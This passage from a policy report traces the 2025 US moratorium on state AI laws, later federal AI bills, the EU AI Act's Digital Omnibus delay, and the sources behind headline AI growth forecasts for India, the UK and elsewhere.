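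Supporters had better arguments than these figures. Obernolte said that large companies could cope with a thousand state laws but "two innovators in a garage" could not. Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on small firms, but a state can exempt small firms without also exempting OpenAI, Meta and Google, which had themselves argued that state rules would hold AI back, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

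Obernolte also said that states with their own privacy laws had become the main opponents of a national one, and that Congress had to act before the same thing happened with AI. He wanted the moratorium to last months rather than ten years and to get everyone to negotiate. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, thought it would instead remove the pressure on Congress to act. Her objection is persuasive, because a company that dislikes regulation has little reason to negotiate while a ten-year moratorium protects it.

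Bhargava estimated that many Chinese models were 85 to 90 percent of the way to the best American ones. That is a reason to worry about speed, but nobody identified an American model that a state law had delayed. Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, noted that China also regulates generative AI, with exemptions for organisations that do not offer it to the public.

The moratorium reached the last step of the four-step check, a prohibition on named bodies for a fixed period, but was weak at the second, a committee's examination of the evidence. In a statement, Democrats reminded the subcommittee that the House Task Force had recommended studying state laws before any decision.

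### How the Senate removed it

Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium in June to fit the Senate's budget rules. He replaced the direct ban with pressure on states through federal broadband money. At the end of the month he agreed on a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee.

| Version | Date in 2025 | Effect on state AI laws | Main exemptions |
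|---|---|---|---|
| House committee | 11 May | No enforcement for ten years | Laws that promote AI or treat it like other technology |
| Full House | 22 May | The same, for systems in interstate commerce | Laws with criminal penalties as well |
| Senate committee | 5 June | Loss of federal broadband money for states that enforce them | General laws |
| Cruz and Blackburn | 29 June | Five years, still tied to broadband money | Child safety and people's voices and likenesses as well |

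The compromise lasted about a day. Its exemptions applied only if a state law did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so a company could still have challenged a child safety law for costing too much. Blackburn withdrew her support and said that the text could let large technology companies keep exploiting children, creators and conservatives. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, opposed. Cruz voted for the amendment too. The margin exaggerates how many senators had rejected the growth argument, because the compromise's supporters had nothing to gain by opposing the amendment once the compromise had failed.

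Child safety was also the most prominent objection in the House. Kathy Castor and Darren Soto, both Florida Democrats, spoke at the May hearing about Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Orlando who killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot made by Character.AI. Thierer answered that general laws could protect children. Kak replied that such laws mostly apply after the harm is done, when no court could bring the boy back.

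In defending creators' rights, Blackburn was defending the music industry in her own state, Tennessee. The industry had won a state law in 2024 against cloning a singer's voice. The third objection, to the loss of states' powers, united politicians who disagreed about AI. Forty attorneys general wrote to Congress, and 17 Republican governors asked the Senate to drop the clause. Inside Global Tech reported that Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, was an exception. He had signed his state's AI law but supported a moratorium of two to four years.

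Unlike the growth forecasts, these objections let members name a victim, a state law already in force, or a constituent who would lose out if that law were suspended. They also gave conservative Republicans reasons to oppose the clause without opposing growth.

Catastrophic risk played a small part. Nobody at the May hearing discussed a catastrophic accident or the loss of human control. Heather came closest when he argued against Europe's disclosure rules by warning that they could help people misuse powerful systems. Thierer praised California's governor for vetoing a major AI bill in 2024, but did not mention that the bill addressed catastrophic harm from the largest models.

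A few people outside the hearing made a broader argument. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in June 2025 that AI was advancing too fast for a ten-year ban and that his company had found dangerous behaviour in its tests. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, regretted her vote for the House bill because nobody knew what AI could do in ten years. The moratorium would have blocked the laws that California and New York passed a few months later for the most powerful models. Its defeat protected the states' power to act on catastrophic risk, although most of its opponents were worried about other harms.

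### The executive order

House leaders tried again in late 2025 to attach a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out. President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December, repeating the argument that 50 different sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups.

A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so Trump used indirect methods. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state AI laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state rules but exempt state laws on child safety, the objection that had done most to defeat the moratorium.

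### From no rules to one set of rules

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability in cyberattacks. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the White House had dismissed national security risks from AI and mostly tried to override state safety laws, but its position shifted markedly after the announcement.

In June Obernolte and Trahan, who had opposed each other over the moratorium, published a joint draft called the Great American AI Act. It would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), mainly laws on developing models (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish frameworks for managing risk. This was a much better offer than the 2025 moratorium, because the states would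 give up some powers for a shorter time and the public would get federal rules in return.

The draft also reversed the treatment of different harms, as its main target was now state laws on model development, which deal most directly with catastrophic risk. Bullock called the draft the best federal safety framework so far for the most advanced models, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. He still opposed it because, he said, state laws did "far more" for child safety and consumers, as ArcaMax reported. Industry, civil society and labour groups all objected to the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

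On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its sponsors. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. He said that Congress must regulate "without undermining American innovation" and keep the country the global leader in AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The patchwork argument remained, but it now served as a reason for national duties on developers. His co-sponsor Scott Franklin, also a Republican, stressed that the bill targeted only a handful of companies, which addresses the worry about the two innovators in a garage.

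Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals on the most advanced models that Congress had by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

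| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests models | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding safety standards and limits on the pace of development |

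The SAFE AI Act departs furthest from the growth argument, because it treats the speed of AI development as a danger, while supporters of the 2025 moratorium wanted to protect it. Under the act, a federal testing centre could require companies to stay within limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain human oversight, which would let it forbid fully automated AI research. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, by which time the models could have changed greatly.

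Republicans had not given up the argument. Representative Nathaniel Moran wrote in the same publication's election series that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast. Only one Republican, Maloy, formally backs any of the three proposals. Obernolte does not sponsor the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan said they were still talking.

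## How did competitiveness change the European Parliament's approach to AI?

The European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act by a large majority in March 2024, but in June 2026 it voted to delay the Act's main duties by 12 to 16 months. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had hoped since at least 2020 that AI would make Europe more competitive, and in 2025 many also began to argue that EU rules were making Europe less competitive. EU institutions were already looking for ways to lighten the Act by May 2025, when supporters of a moratorium on American state AI laws cited it as a warning against strict rules.

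### The special committee

Parliament set up its Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age on 18 June 2020 to study the effects of AI and propose a long-term plan for the EU. The committee, chaired by the Romanian liberal Dragoş Tudorache, had 34 full members and had held 30 hearings by March 2022, according to Chiappetta's *Navigating the AI frontier* (2023). It covered subjects ranging from industry and jobs to health and government services.

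The full Parliament adopted the committee's final report on 3 May 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. At this stage, MEPs treated competition as a reason to make rules early. They warned in the report that the EU had fallen behind in the global competition over AI, and that undemocratic powers might set the technology's standards if the EU did not. They also warned about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

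Chiappetta studied how MEPs talked about bias, using 42 statements from two committee hearings in autumn 2021, one on bias and one on data. MEPs described AI as both a danger and a source of innovation, and most distrusted it. One cited Austria's scoring of job seekers and the Dutch use of algorithms to find benefit fraud, which mostly penalised people in poorer neighbourhoods.

Other members doubted that the problem was serious. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative, asked whether a decision based on objective data could be discriminatory. Adriana Maldonado López, a Spanish social democrat, trusted AI systems to correct their own biases. Chiappetta concluded that MEPs understood AI poorly and had not decided whether its designer, operator or regulator should be responsible for harm.

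The committee had not originally treated bias as a central topic, but it added the hearing after expert witnesses raised the matter. The hearing took place on 30 November 2021, the month the draft report was due, which left the committee little time to act on it. Chiappetta chose the two hearings because they dealt with bias, so they cannot show how much attention bias received at the other 28. Chiappetta also acknowledges that MEPs' questions may reflect their parties' positions rather than their own views.

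### The AI Act and its risk tiers

The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, while the special committee was still working. Parliament adopted its amendments in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. MEPs wanted to ban live face recognition in public places and emotion recognition at work and in schools, and to place duties on developers of general-purpose models. In negotiations with the Council, which represents the member states' governments, they agreed to allow some police uses of face recognition. Parliament approved the final Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

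The Act sorts AI systems by the risks of their use. It bans a few practices outright. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight, among other duties. High-risk systems include stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment, education, essential services and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device. Chatbots and image generators are mainly subject to transparency duties, and the Act leaves most other systems alone. It treats general-purpose models separately, according to their capabilities, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) explains. Its strictest duties for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10^25 operations.

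### Stable stories from 2020 to 2024

The researchers Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer found that Parliament's stories about AI remained remarkably stable in these years, even after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, according to *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by CAIS, the German research institute where Goldmann works. MEPs kept presenting AI as something politicians could govern and that needed coordinated regulation. Global competition was already among their themes.

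Goldmann's related conference paper, *Contrasting AI Narratives in Parliaments*, describes its method more clearly. Goldmann hand-coded about 1,400 narratives in 18 European Parliament documents from 2020 to 2024 and 25 documents from the German Bundestag. The coding scheme treats a policy text as a story with a setting, characters and a plot. In both parliaments the most common plot was a "story of control", in which AI causes problems that policy can manage. The second most common was a story of improvement in the European Parliament and a story of decline in the Bundestag. These results are preliminary.

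A stable story about AI is weak evidence of stable policy. In 2023, Parliament added a set of duties on general-purpose models while keeping its underlying story that politicians can control AI. That belief is compatible with strict rules, light rules or a delay.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (Chirita and Chirita, 2026) reports that member states' governments put less emphasis on economic opportunity in their national AI strategies over time. The study used structural topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each text they account for. Governance, compliance and risk management gained weight, while the emphasis on building capacity stayed about the same. The article does not give the number or dates of the strategies, or the size of the shift. The AI Act may explain part of the change, because it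 requires governments to set up authorities and enforce rules.

### The Draghi report

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published *The future of European competitiveness* on 9 September 2024 at the request of the Commission's president. He warned that the EU faced prolonged slow growth and called for at least €750 billion to €800 billion of additional investment a year. He also argued that too much regulation puts European companies at a disadvantage by raising their costs and keeping new firms out of the market. MEPs generally welcomed the report when he presented it to them, but disagreed about its main recommendations, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament welcomes Mario Draghi's report*.

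Draghi attributed Europe's weak competitiveness to low investment and a fragmented single market as well as to regulation. Removing rules costs the EU budget nothing, whereas governments must agree to raise money for large investments. That may help to explain why simplification advanced quickly.

Parliament endorsed the general argument for competitiveness in September 2025, by 407 votes to 161 with 97 abstentions. In the text, MEPs warned that Europe risked becoming irrelevant without further action, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs keep up momentum for Draghi report*. On 25 November, Parliament passed a resolution on EU institutions more narrowly, by 330 to 273 with 38 abstentions.

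In the preamble to its November resolution, *Institutional aspects of the Report on the future of European Competitiveness* (2025), the European Parliament noted Draghi's view that reform should focus on deregulation. It called AI a driver of competitiveness and said the EU lagged behind global leaders. But its request on AI was less deregulatory. It said stronger AI governance must rest on transparency, fundamental rights and the public interest, and asked the Commission to strengthen the role of its AI Office, which helps enforce the AI Act. It named no particular harm from AI.

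### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, six days before that vote, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to amend the AI Act and an aviation safety law. Its main purpose was to delay the duties on high-risk systems. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but companies still lacked harmonised standards, the technical specifications they can follow to show that a system complies. Europe's standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Some member states were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act.

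Parliament gave the bill to its internal market and civil liberties committees, whose respective rapporteurs were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal. Their first draft made only minor changes to the Commission's text, according to Agence Europe's *Revision of AI Act*. The committees made larger changes before adopting a joint report on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The plenary approved Parliament's negotiating position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions.

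The table compares the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position and the final law. It draws on Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by Parliament's research service, and on Parliament's summaries of its votes, including *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Parliament, March 2026 | Final law |
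|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems | Start six months after standards are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | Start on 2 December 2027 | Same as Parliament |
| Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products | Start 12 months after standards are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | Start on 2 August 2028 | Same as Parliament |
| Systems in high-risk fields that their developer judges not to be high-risk | No registration | Simplified registration | Simplified registration |
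| Use of sensitive personal data to correct bias | Allowed in exceptional cases for all AI systems | Only where strictly necessary | Only where strictly necessary |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 November 2026 | From 2 December 2026 |
| Sexual images of people without their consent | No ban | Ban on systems that make them | Ban from 2 December 2026, also covering child sexual abuse material |
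| Products already under other safety laws | Clearer links between the laws | Lighter duties for several, such as medical devices and toys | Machinery follows its own safety law |

Parliament accepted the delay. It was stricter than the Commission on registration, sensitive data, marking and sexual images, but more lenient on products. Parliament was not solely responsible for the stricter terms, because the Council had adopted similar positions on registration, sensitive data and sexual images five days before the committees voted.

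Parliament and the Council failed to agree in April but reached a deal on 7 May (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Parliament's committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions (Agence Europe, *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light*, 2026). The plenary approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), less than a week before the original deadline.

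Between March and June, abstentions in plenary rose from 23 to 174, and the share of votes in favour fell from 89 to 65 percent. Members' reasons cannot be determined from the totals. Members could object to the deal because it gave machinery a carve-out, or because it did not give one to medical devices and toys.

### What evidence the committees had

The Commission prepared no separate impact assessment because it considered its amendments "technical in nature". Its own guidelines call for one when a proposal may have a major impact or when the Commission has a choice between policy options. Parliament had asked in September 2025 for an assessment of every legislative proposal, as Niestadt notes, but the committees voted without one. If they had waited, the duties would have started in August before the standards were available, so the deadline gave members a reason to accept limited evidence.

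The committees had the Commission's estimate that companies would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that, €222.75 million, would come from ending companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. Delaying the high-risk rules would save between €68 million and €204 million, and extending small firms' privileges to mid-sized companies would save €2.5 million. The estimates that Niestadt reports include no figure for the harm that the delayed duties might have prevented.

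Even the full €429.5 million is less than 0.1 percent of the extra investment Draghi wanted each year, so the direct savings could do little for European growth. Supporters therefore have to rely on the claim that lighter rules encourage companies to develop and use more AI. The biggest saving would have come from removing the AI literacy duty, which had nothing to do with missing standards, the main reason for acting quickly. The committees gave up part of that saving by requiring companies to "support" AI literacy instead. They justified the softer wording with "experience shared by stakeholders", according to PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline* (2026).

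The Commission had consulted the public for four weeks in September and October 2025. Most respondents supported simplification, and several business representatives wanted later dates for the high-risk rules. Campaign groups and citizens disputed the need for a delay. Small and medium-sized companies, whose needs are often used to justify simplification, asked for guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law.

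The internal market committee also had an independent study, Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė's *A Digital Omnibus* (2026), based on documents and expert interviews. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė advised Parliament to separate measures that only remove duplication from those that change how safeguards work, and to demand clearer evidence for each major amendment. They warned that companies might neglect training if it became voluntary, and that an unpredictable start date would make it harder for companies to plan, a problem the fixed dates solved.

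Agence Europe's *Independent study by European Parliament confirms accusations of "deregulation"* presented the study as support for the critics. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė were more cautious. They called the package contested and found that its most far-reaching changes were to data protection law, which the Commission wanted to amend through a different bill.

Lobby groups got only some of what they wanted. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and Parliament adopted both. This is weak evidence of influence, because the dates were already the latest ones in the Commission's proposal and the Council had chosen them too. CCIA Europe also wanted a one-year grace period for marking AI content and got four months. Telecoms companies supported ending registration for systems that developers judged not to be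 high-risk, but Parliament sided with the consumer groups, doctors and data protection authorities who opposed it. Consumer and campaign groups failed to stop the delay.

### Did 2025 and 2026 break the pattern?

Goldmann and Plümer's study ends in 2024, and Chirita and Chirita studied governments, so neither shows whether Parliament's story changed afterwards. Its later texts suggest that much of it stayed the same. In their March amendments, MEPs told the AI Office to promote innovation, competitiveness and the protection of fundamental rights, without ranking them. They still assumed that politicians could govern AI and achieve both growth and the protection of rights.

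In May 2026 Parliament voted 527 to 62, with 59 abstentions, to adopt a report on AI and trade drafted by the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei. MEPs predicted that AI could speed up exports and imports. They also asked the Commission to study AI's effects on workers' rights and the environment whenever it assesses a trade agreement, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on Commission to assess impact of trade agreements*. This request is firmer than most of the requests about harm in India's report because it specifies who should act and when.

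The clearest change was in the problem members wanted to solve. At the 2021 hearings, they worried about opaque systems, private power and unfair decisions by public authorities. By November 2025, a majority had also endorsed the view that the EU's own rules hold it back. In Entman's terms, members had first treated regulation as the remedy, and the majority now treated it as the cause of a problem.

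Draghi's competitiveness argument helped put simplification on the agenda, but the majority for the delay was probably so large because the standards were not ready. The missing standards gave MEPs who cared little for deregulation a practical reason to vote for a delay. In November, 273 members opposed the resolution on Draghi's report, but only 45 opposed the Omnibus in March, so many who rejected the first must have accepted the second or abstained. The comparison is rough, because the November resolution also called for treaty reform and more majority voting, which members could oppose for unrelated reasons.

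The June 2024 elections had also moved Parliament to the right. A briefing by the European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) cites pressure from technology companies and foreign diplomats.

### Simplification or a weakening of safeguards?

The two rapporteurs described the final law differently. Kokalari told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and cutting red tape. McNamara said the law gave companies legal certainty "while preserving the AI Act's architecture", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

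McNamara's description fits most of the text. The risk tiers remain, and the Omnibus added a ban. Companies had good reason to want standards before their duties began, and the economist Daniel Schnurr of the think tank CERRE considered the longer timetable reasonable. Letting developers use sensitive data can also help them find discrimination, since checking whether software rejects more applicants of one ethnic group requires knowing who belongs to it.

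Critics saw the same text as a retreat. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, calls it "a rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply". EDF says the changes give greater priority to companies' interests. Both objections are strongest against the delay. Suppose that hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant in January 2027. The original timetable would already have required its developer to manage the risk of bias and allow human oversight, but under the Omnibus these duties begin 11 months after the rejection. The applicant can still rely on discrimination and data protection law, but usually only after the harm, and may never learn that the software was at fault. Standards make compliance easier to prove, but the Act does not require companies to use them, so the duties could have started without them.

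The permanent changes are smaller. The final law narrows the definition of "safety component", so AI in a product is exempt from the high-risk duties if it only assists users or improves performance and its failure would endanger nobody. Machinery makers must still ensure an equivalent level of health and safety under machinery law. Mid-sized companies get simpler paperwork and more lenient treatment over fines.

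The Omnibus kept the duties that had applied since August 2025 to developers of general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk. The committees also asked developers to document serious incidents with such models more consistently. In Europe, competitiveness arguments therefore mostly delayed protection against everyday harms such as unfair hiring and lending. The bipartisan American draft of June 2026 took nearly the opposite approach, targeting mainly state laws on model development.

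Some of the law's critics thought it did too little for companies. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association, had urged the EU in *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026) to pass the delay quickly and debate deeper reform separately. A separate debate would have let MEPs examine each change to a safeguard without a deadline, though DIGITALEUROPE wanted the time to loosen the Act further. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Raposo regards the Act as excessive regulation and the changes as "more cosmetic than real". By July neither industry nor digital rights groups were satisfied, according to Stan's *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (2026).

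Whether the delay remains temporary depends largely on the standards. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management for AI developers, and were still working on the rest. The committees had asked the Commission to have support for companies ready in time "to avoid further application delays". If the standards are late again in 2027, companies can repeat the argument that succeeded in 2026. But the Commission could not grant a second delay by itself, because the dates are now fixed in law and only Parliament and the Council can change them.

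## Where do the growth figures in these reports come from?

The European Commission itemised what companies would save under the Digital Omnibus. Committees seldom get that much detail about growth forecasts, some of which are a thousand times larger than those savings. India's forecasts are the easiest to trace, because officials repeated them for years in almost the same words.

### India's two forecasts

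When the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology asked what AI could do for the economy, the electronics ministry answered that AI would add $450 billion to $500 billion to GDP by 2025, "accounting for 10%" of a GDP target of $5 trillion, and $967 billion to the economy by 2035. The ministry named no source in that answer.

The $500 billion is 10 percent of India's $5 trillion target, but $967 billion is 19 percent. The committee's introduction applies the 10 percent only to the $967 billion. The target is also a poor basis for measuring a gain in 2035, because India meant to reach it in the mid-2020s.

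The 2025 forecast comes from the trade association Nasscom. Nasscom's summary of its August 2020 report, *Unlocking Value from Data and AI*, gives the same range and 10 percent, but calls the $5 trillion a "pre-COVID-19" aspiration. It says that data and AI together "could" add this much, and that India would need a coordinated programme to get it. The ministry's answer to the committee left out data and replaced "could add" with "is expected to add". Nasscom expected nearly 45 percent of the gain to come from three sectors, led by consumer goods and retail with $90 billion to $95 billion, according to Rediff's *Data, AI can add $450-500 bn to India's GDP by 2025* (2020). Nasscom's summary does not describe the method.

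The heads of Tata Sons, Wipro and Microsoft India were among the report's reviewers, according to Analytics India Magazine's *AI Has The Potential To Add $450-$500 Bn To India's GDP*. The Hindu reported that the electronics minister at the time released the report in person. His ministry later gave Parliament the report's growth figure as if it were the ministry's own expectation.

The 2035 forecast comes from Accenture, a consultancy that sells AI services, and the original figure is $957 billion. Accenture's *Artificial intelligence could add $957 billion to Indian economy* (2017) explains that the company worked with Frontier Economics to compare expected growth under current assumptions with growth in an economy that had absorbed AI. Consultancy.in's *AI could contribute nearly $1 trillion to Indian economy by 2035* (2018) breaks the figure down. Accenture expected output in 2035 to be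 $6,397 billion without AI and $7,354 billion with it, a difference of 15 percent. Of the $957 billion, $597 billion came from "augmentation", meaning that workers and equipment get more done, and $277 billion from automation. Only $83 billion, less than a tenth of the total, came from total factor productivity, which is output gained from better methods rather than more labour or capital. Economists usually measure a technology's lasting effect on growth by total factor productivity.

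An Indian government site, IndBiz (2017), quoted Accenture's figure correctly. By November 2022 the number had become 967 in a PIB press release, *Narendra Modi Government to Assume the Chair of Global Partnership on AI*, most likely through a copying mistake. The release also contains the 10 percent claim and calls AI a "kinetic enabler", an odd phrase that the committee used in its 2026 report, so the committee's text almost certainly comes from it.

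Later reports made the origin of the figures harder to see. Lokmat Times credited them to the electronics ministry, and IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, credited them to a staffing company called TeamLease. When the parliamentary committee reported in 2026, Suryamurthy (2026) wrote in *AI Set to Add Nearly $1 Trillion to India's Economy by 2035* that the committee itself had "projected" the gains, although the forecasts came from a trade association and a consultancy. Suryamurthy also replaced the expired date of 2025 with "in the near term".

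### Did the 2025 forecast come true?

No published test of the forecast appears to exist. Nasscom came closest in 2022, when it wrote that AI's projected potential "needs a reality check" and surveyed 350 companies. The survey measured how ready the companies were to use AI, which averaged 2.45 out of 4, but not any effect on GDP. Nasscom also moved the date of the $500 billion from 2025 to the 2026 financial year in one passage but kept 2025 in another.

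India's AI market was worth $7.63 billion in 2024, according to PIB, the government's press office, and would have reached about $11 billion in 2025 if it grew by 40 percent. For Nasscom's forecast to have come true, every dollar that Indians spent on AI in 2025 would have had to produce more than $40 of extra output that same year. Users gain more from a technology than they pay for it, and Nasscom also counted the gains from data, but a return that large is very hard to believe.

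The government had a newer forecast six months before the committee reported. *AI for Viksit Bharat* (2025), published by the government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, with analysis by the consultancy McKinsey, starts from the government's target of 8 percent annual growth. That would bring India's GDP to $8.3 trillion in 2035, compared with $6.6 trillion if growth continues at 5.7 percent. According to the report, wider use of AI in industry would close 30 to 35 percent of the $1.7 trillion gap, AI in research and development at least 20 to 30 percent, and technology services 15 to 20 percent.

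The $1.7 trillion gap depends on the government's ambition and would be the same size if AI did not exist. NITI Aayog attributes three shares of the gap to AI, which add up to between 65 and 85 percent. The first share is worth $510 billion to $595 billion, which IBEF's *Increased adoption of AI can add US$ 500-600 billion to GDP* (2025) rounds in its title. Nasscom had forecast nearly the same sum for a date ten years earlier. Three months after the IBEF article, a PIB note attributed the full $1.7 trillion to AI.

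Some of the same people were involved in Nasscom's 2020 report and NITI Aayog's 2025 forecast. Debjani Ghosh was president of Nasscom in 2020 and is now chief architect of the NITI Aayog unit behind the forecast. N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of Tata Sons, reviewed Nasscom's report and sat on NITI Aayog's ten-member expert council. The council also included two people from McKinsey, but no one from a trade union or consumer group. These people know Indian industry well, but most of them work for companies that will sell or buy AI, so a committee relying on their forecasts needed a second opinion.

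### What "adds to GDP" can mean

A headline such as "AI will add $500 billion" does not show whether the sum is one year's extra output or a total over many years. The consultancy EY (2023) estimated that generative AI could add $1.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion to India's GDP over seven years. In the last of those years, the gain would be $359 billion to $438 billion, or 5.9 to 7.2 percent of GDP. Goldman Sachs' *AI Will Define the Next Era* gives the same seven-year range as the amount added "by 2030", without mentioning that it is a running total. A reader who takes it for one year's gain will overestimate the last year's gain more than threefold.

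The British government's best-known figure has a similar problem. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI-fuelled industrial strategy*, the government announced in January 2025 that AI could be worth "up to an average £47 billion" a year over a decade. It based this on an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that AI could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year "if AI is fully embraced". The £47 billion is 1.5 percent of about £3.1 trillion, roughly the size of the British economy, so it seems to be the gain added each year on top of earlier years' gains. After ten years the economy would be about £470 billion larger. The government's press release included three qualifications ("if fully realised", "up to", "as much as"), which make £47 billion a ceiling, but speakers who quote the number tend to drop them.

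Headline growth figures depend heavily on the choice of measure. In *The UK's £1 Trillion AI Opportunity Methodology*, BCG, also a consultancy, assumed that AI would raise productivity by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points a year. The top of that range is about half the IMF's maximum. BCG's headline figure is still twenty times the government's because BCG added up ten years of extra output, which came to between £400 billion and £1 trillion.

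At a Senate hearing in 2023, Stuart Russell valued general AI at $14 quadrillion. He did not explain the figure there, but he had explained a nearly identical one in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). If AI could give everyone on Earth the living standard of a rich country, world output would rise about tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. To value that extra $674 trillion a year forever in today's money, economists reduce income by a fixed percentage for each year it lies in the future. At 5 percent a year, the total is $674 trillion divided by 0.05, or about $13.5 quadrillion. The calculation assumes machines that can do everything people can, so it is not a forecast. Russell used it to show how strong the incentive to build such machines is, and therefore how urgent it is to learn to control them.

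| Figure | Calculated by | What the sum measures |
|---|---|---|
| $957 billion, India | Accenture | Extra output in the year 2035 |
| $1.2-1.5 trillion, India | EY | Total over seven years |
| £47 billion a year, UK | UK government, from an IMF growth rate | Apparently, the step up in output each year |
| £400 billion-£1 trillion, UK | BCG | Total over ten years |
| $14 quadrillion, world | Stuart Russell | Present value of all future extra income |

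The European Parliament's web page on AI's opportunities and threats gives a percentage instead, a labour productivity gain of 11 to 37 percent by 2035, and credits Parliament's own think tank. The ends of that range match Accenture's 2016 results for Spain and Sweden, which it also modelled with Frontier Economics. If that is the source, the European and Indian figures both come from one consultancy's approach, and legislators who see them agree have only one piece of evidence. The 26-point spread would also reflect differences between countries, but readers will probably take it for uncertainty about the EU as a whole.

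Even a clearly labelled sum may be gross or net. Suppose a law firm uses AI to draft contracts and earns £1 million more, of which £700,000 would otherwise have gone to a rival without AI. The firm has gained £1 million, but the economy has gained only £300,000. Job figures can also be gross or net. NITI Aayog quotes a World Economic Forum estimate that 69 million jobs would be created worldwide within five years and 83 million would be lost, and a politician could truthfully mention only the 69 million.

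A growth estimate also depends on the baseline, the path the economy would have followed without AI. A baseline drawn from past growth already includes the usual gains from new technology, such as those from computers and the internet. If AI's gains partly continue that pattern, a forecaster who adds all of them to the baseline counts some growth twice.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Economists have a more transparent way to estimate AI's effect. Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, set it out that year in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He drew on a standard result in growth accounting:

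gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of GDP from tasks that AI performs or assists × average cost saving on those tasks

Even a very large improvement in a small task changes GDP very little. If an economy's output is £1,000 and processing invoices accounts for £50 of it, AI that makes this work 20 percent cheaper saves £10, a gain of 1 percent. Making the work free would save £50, a gain of only 5 percent.

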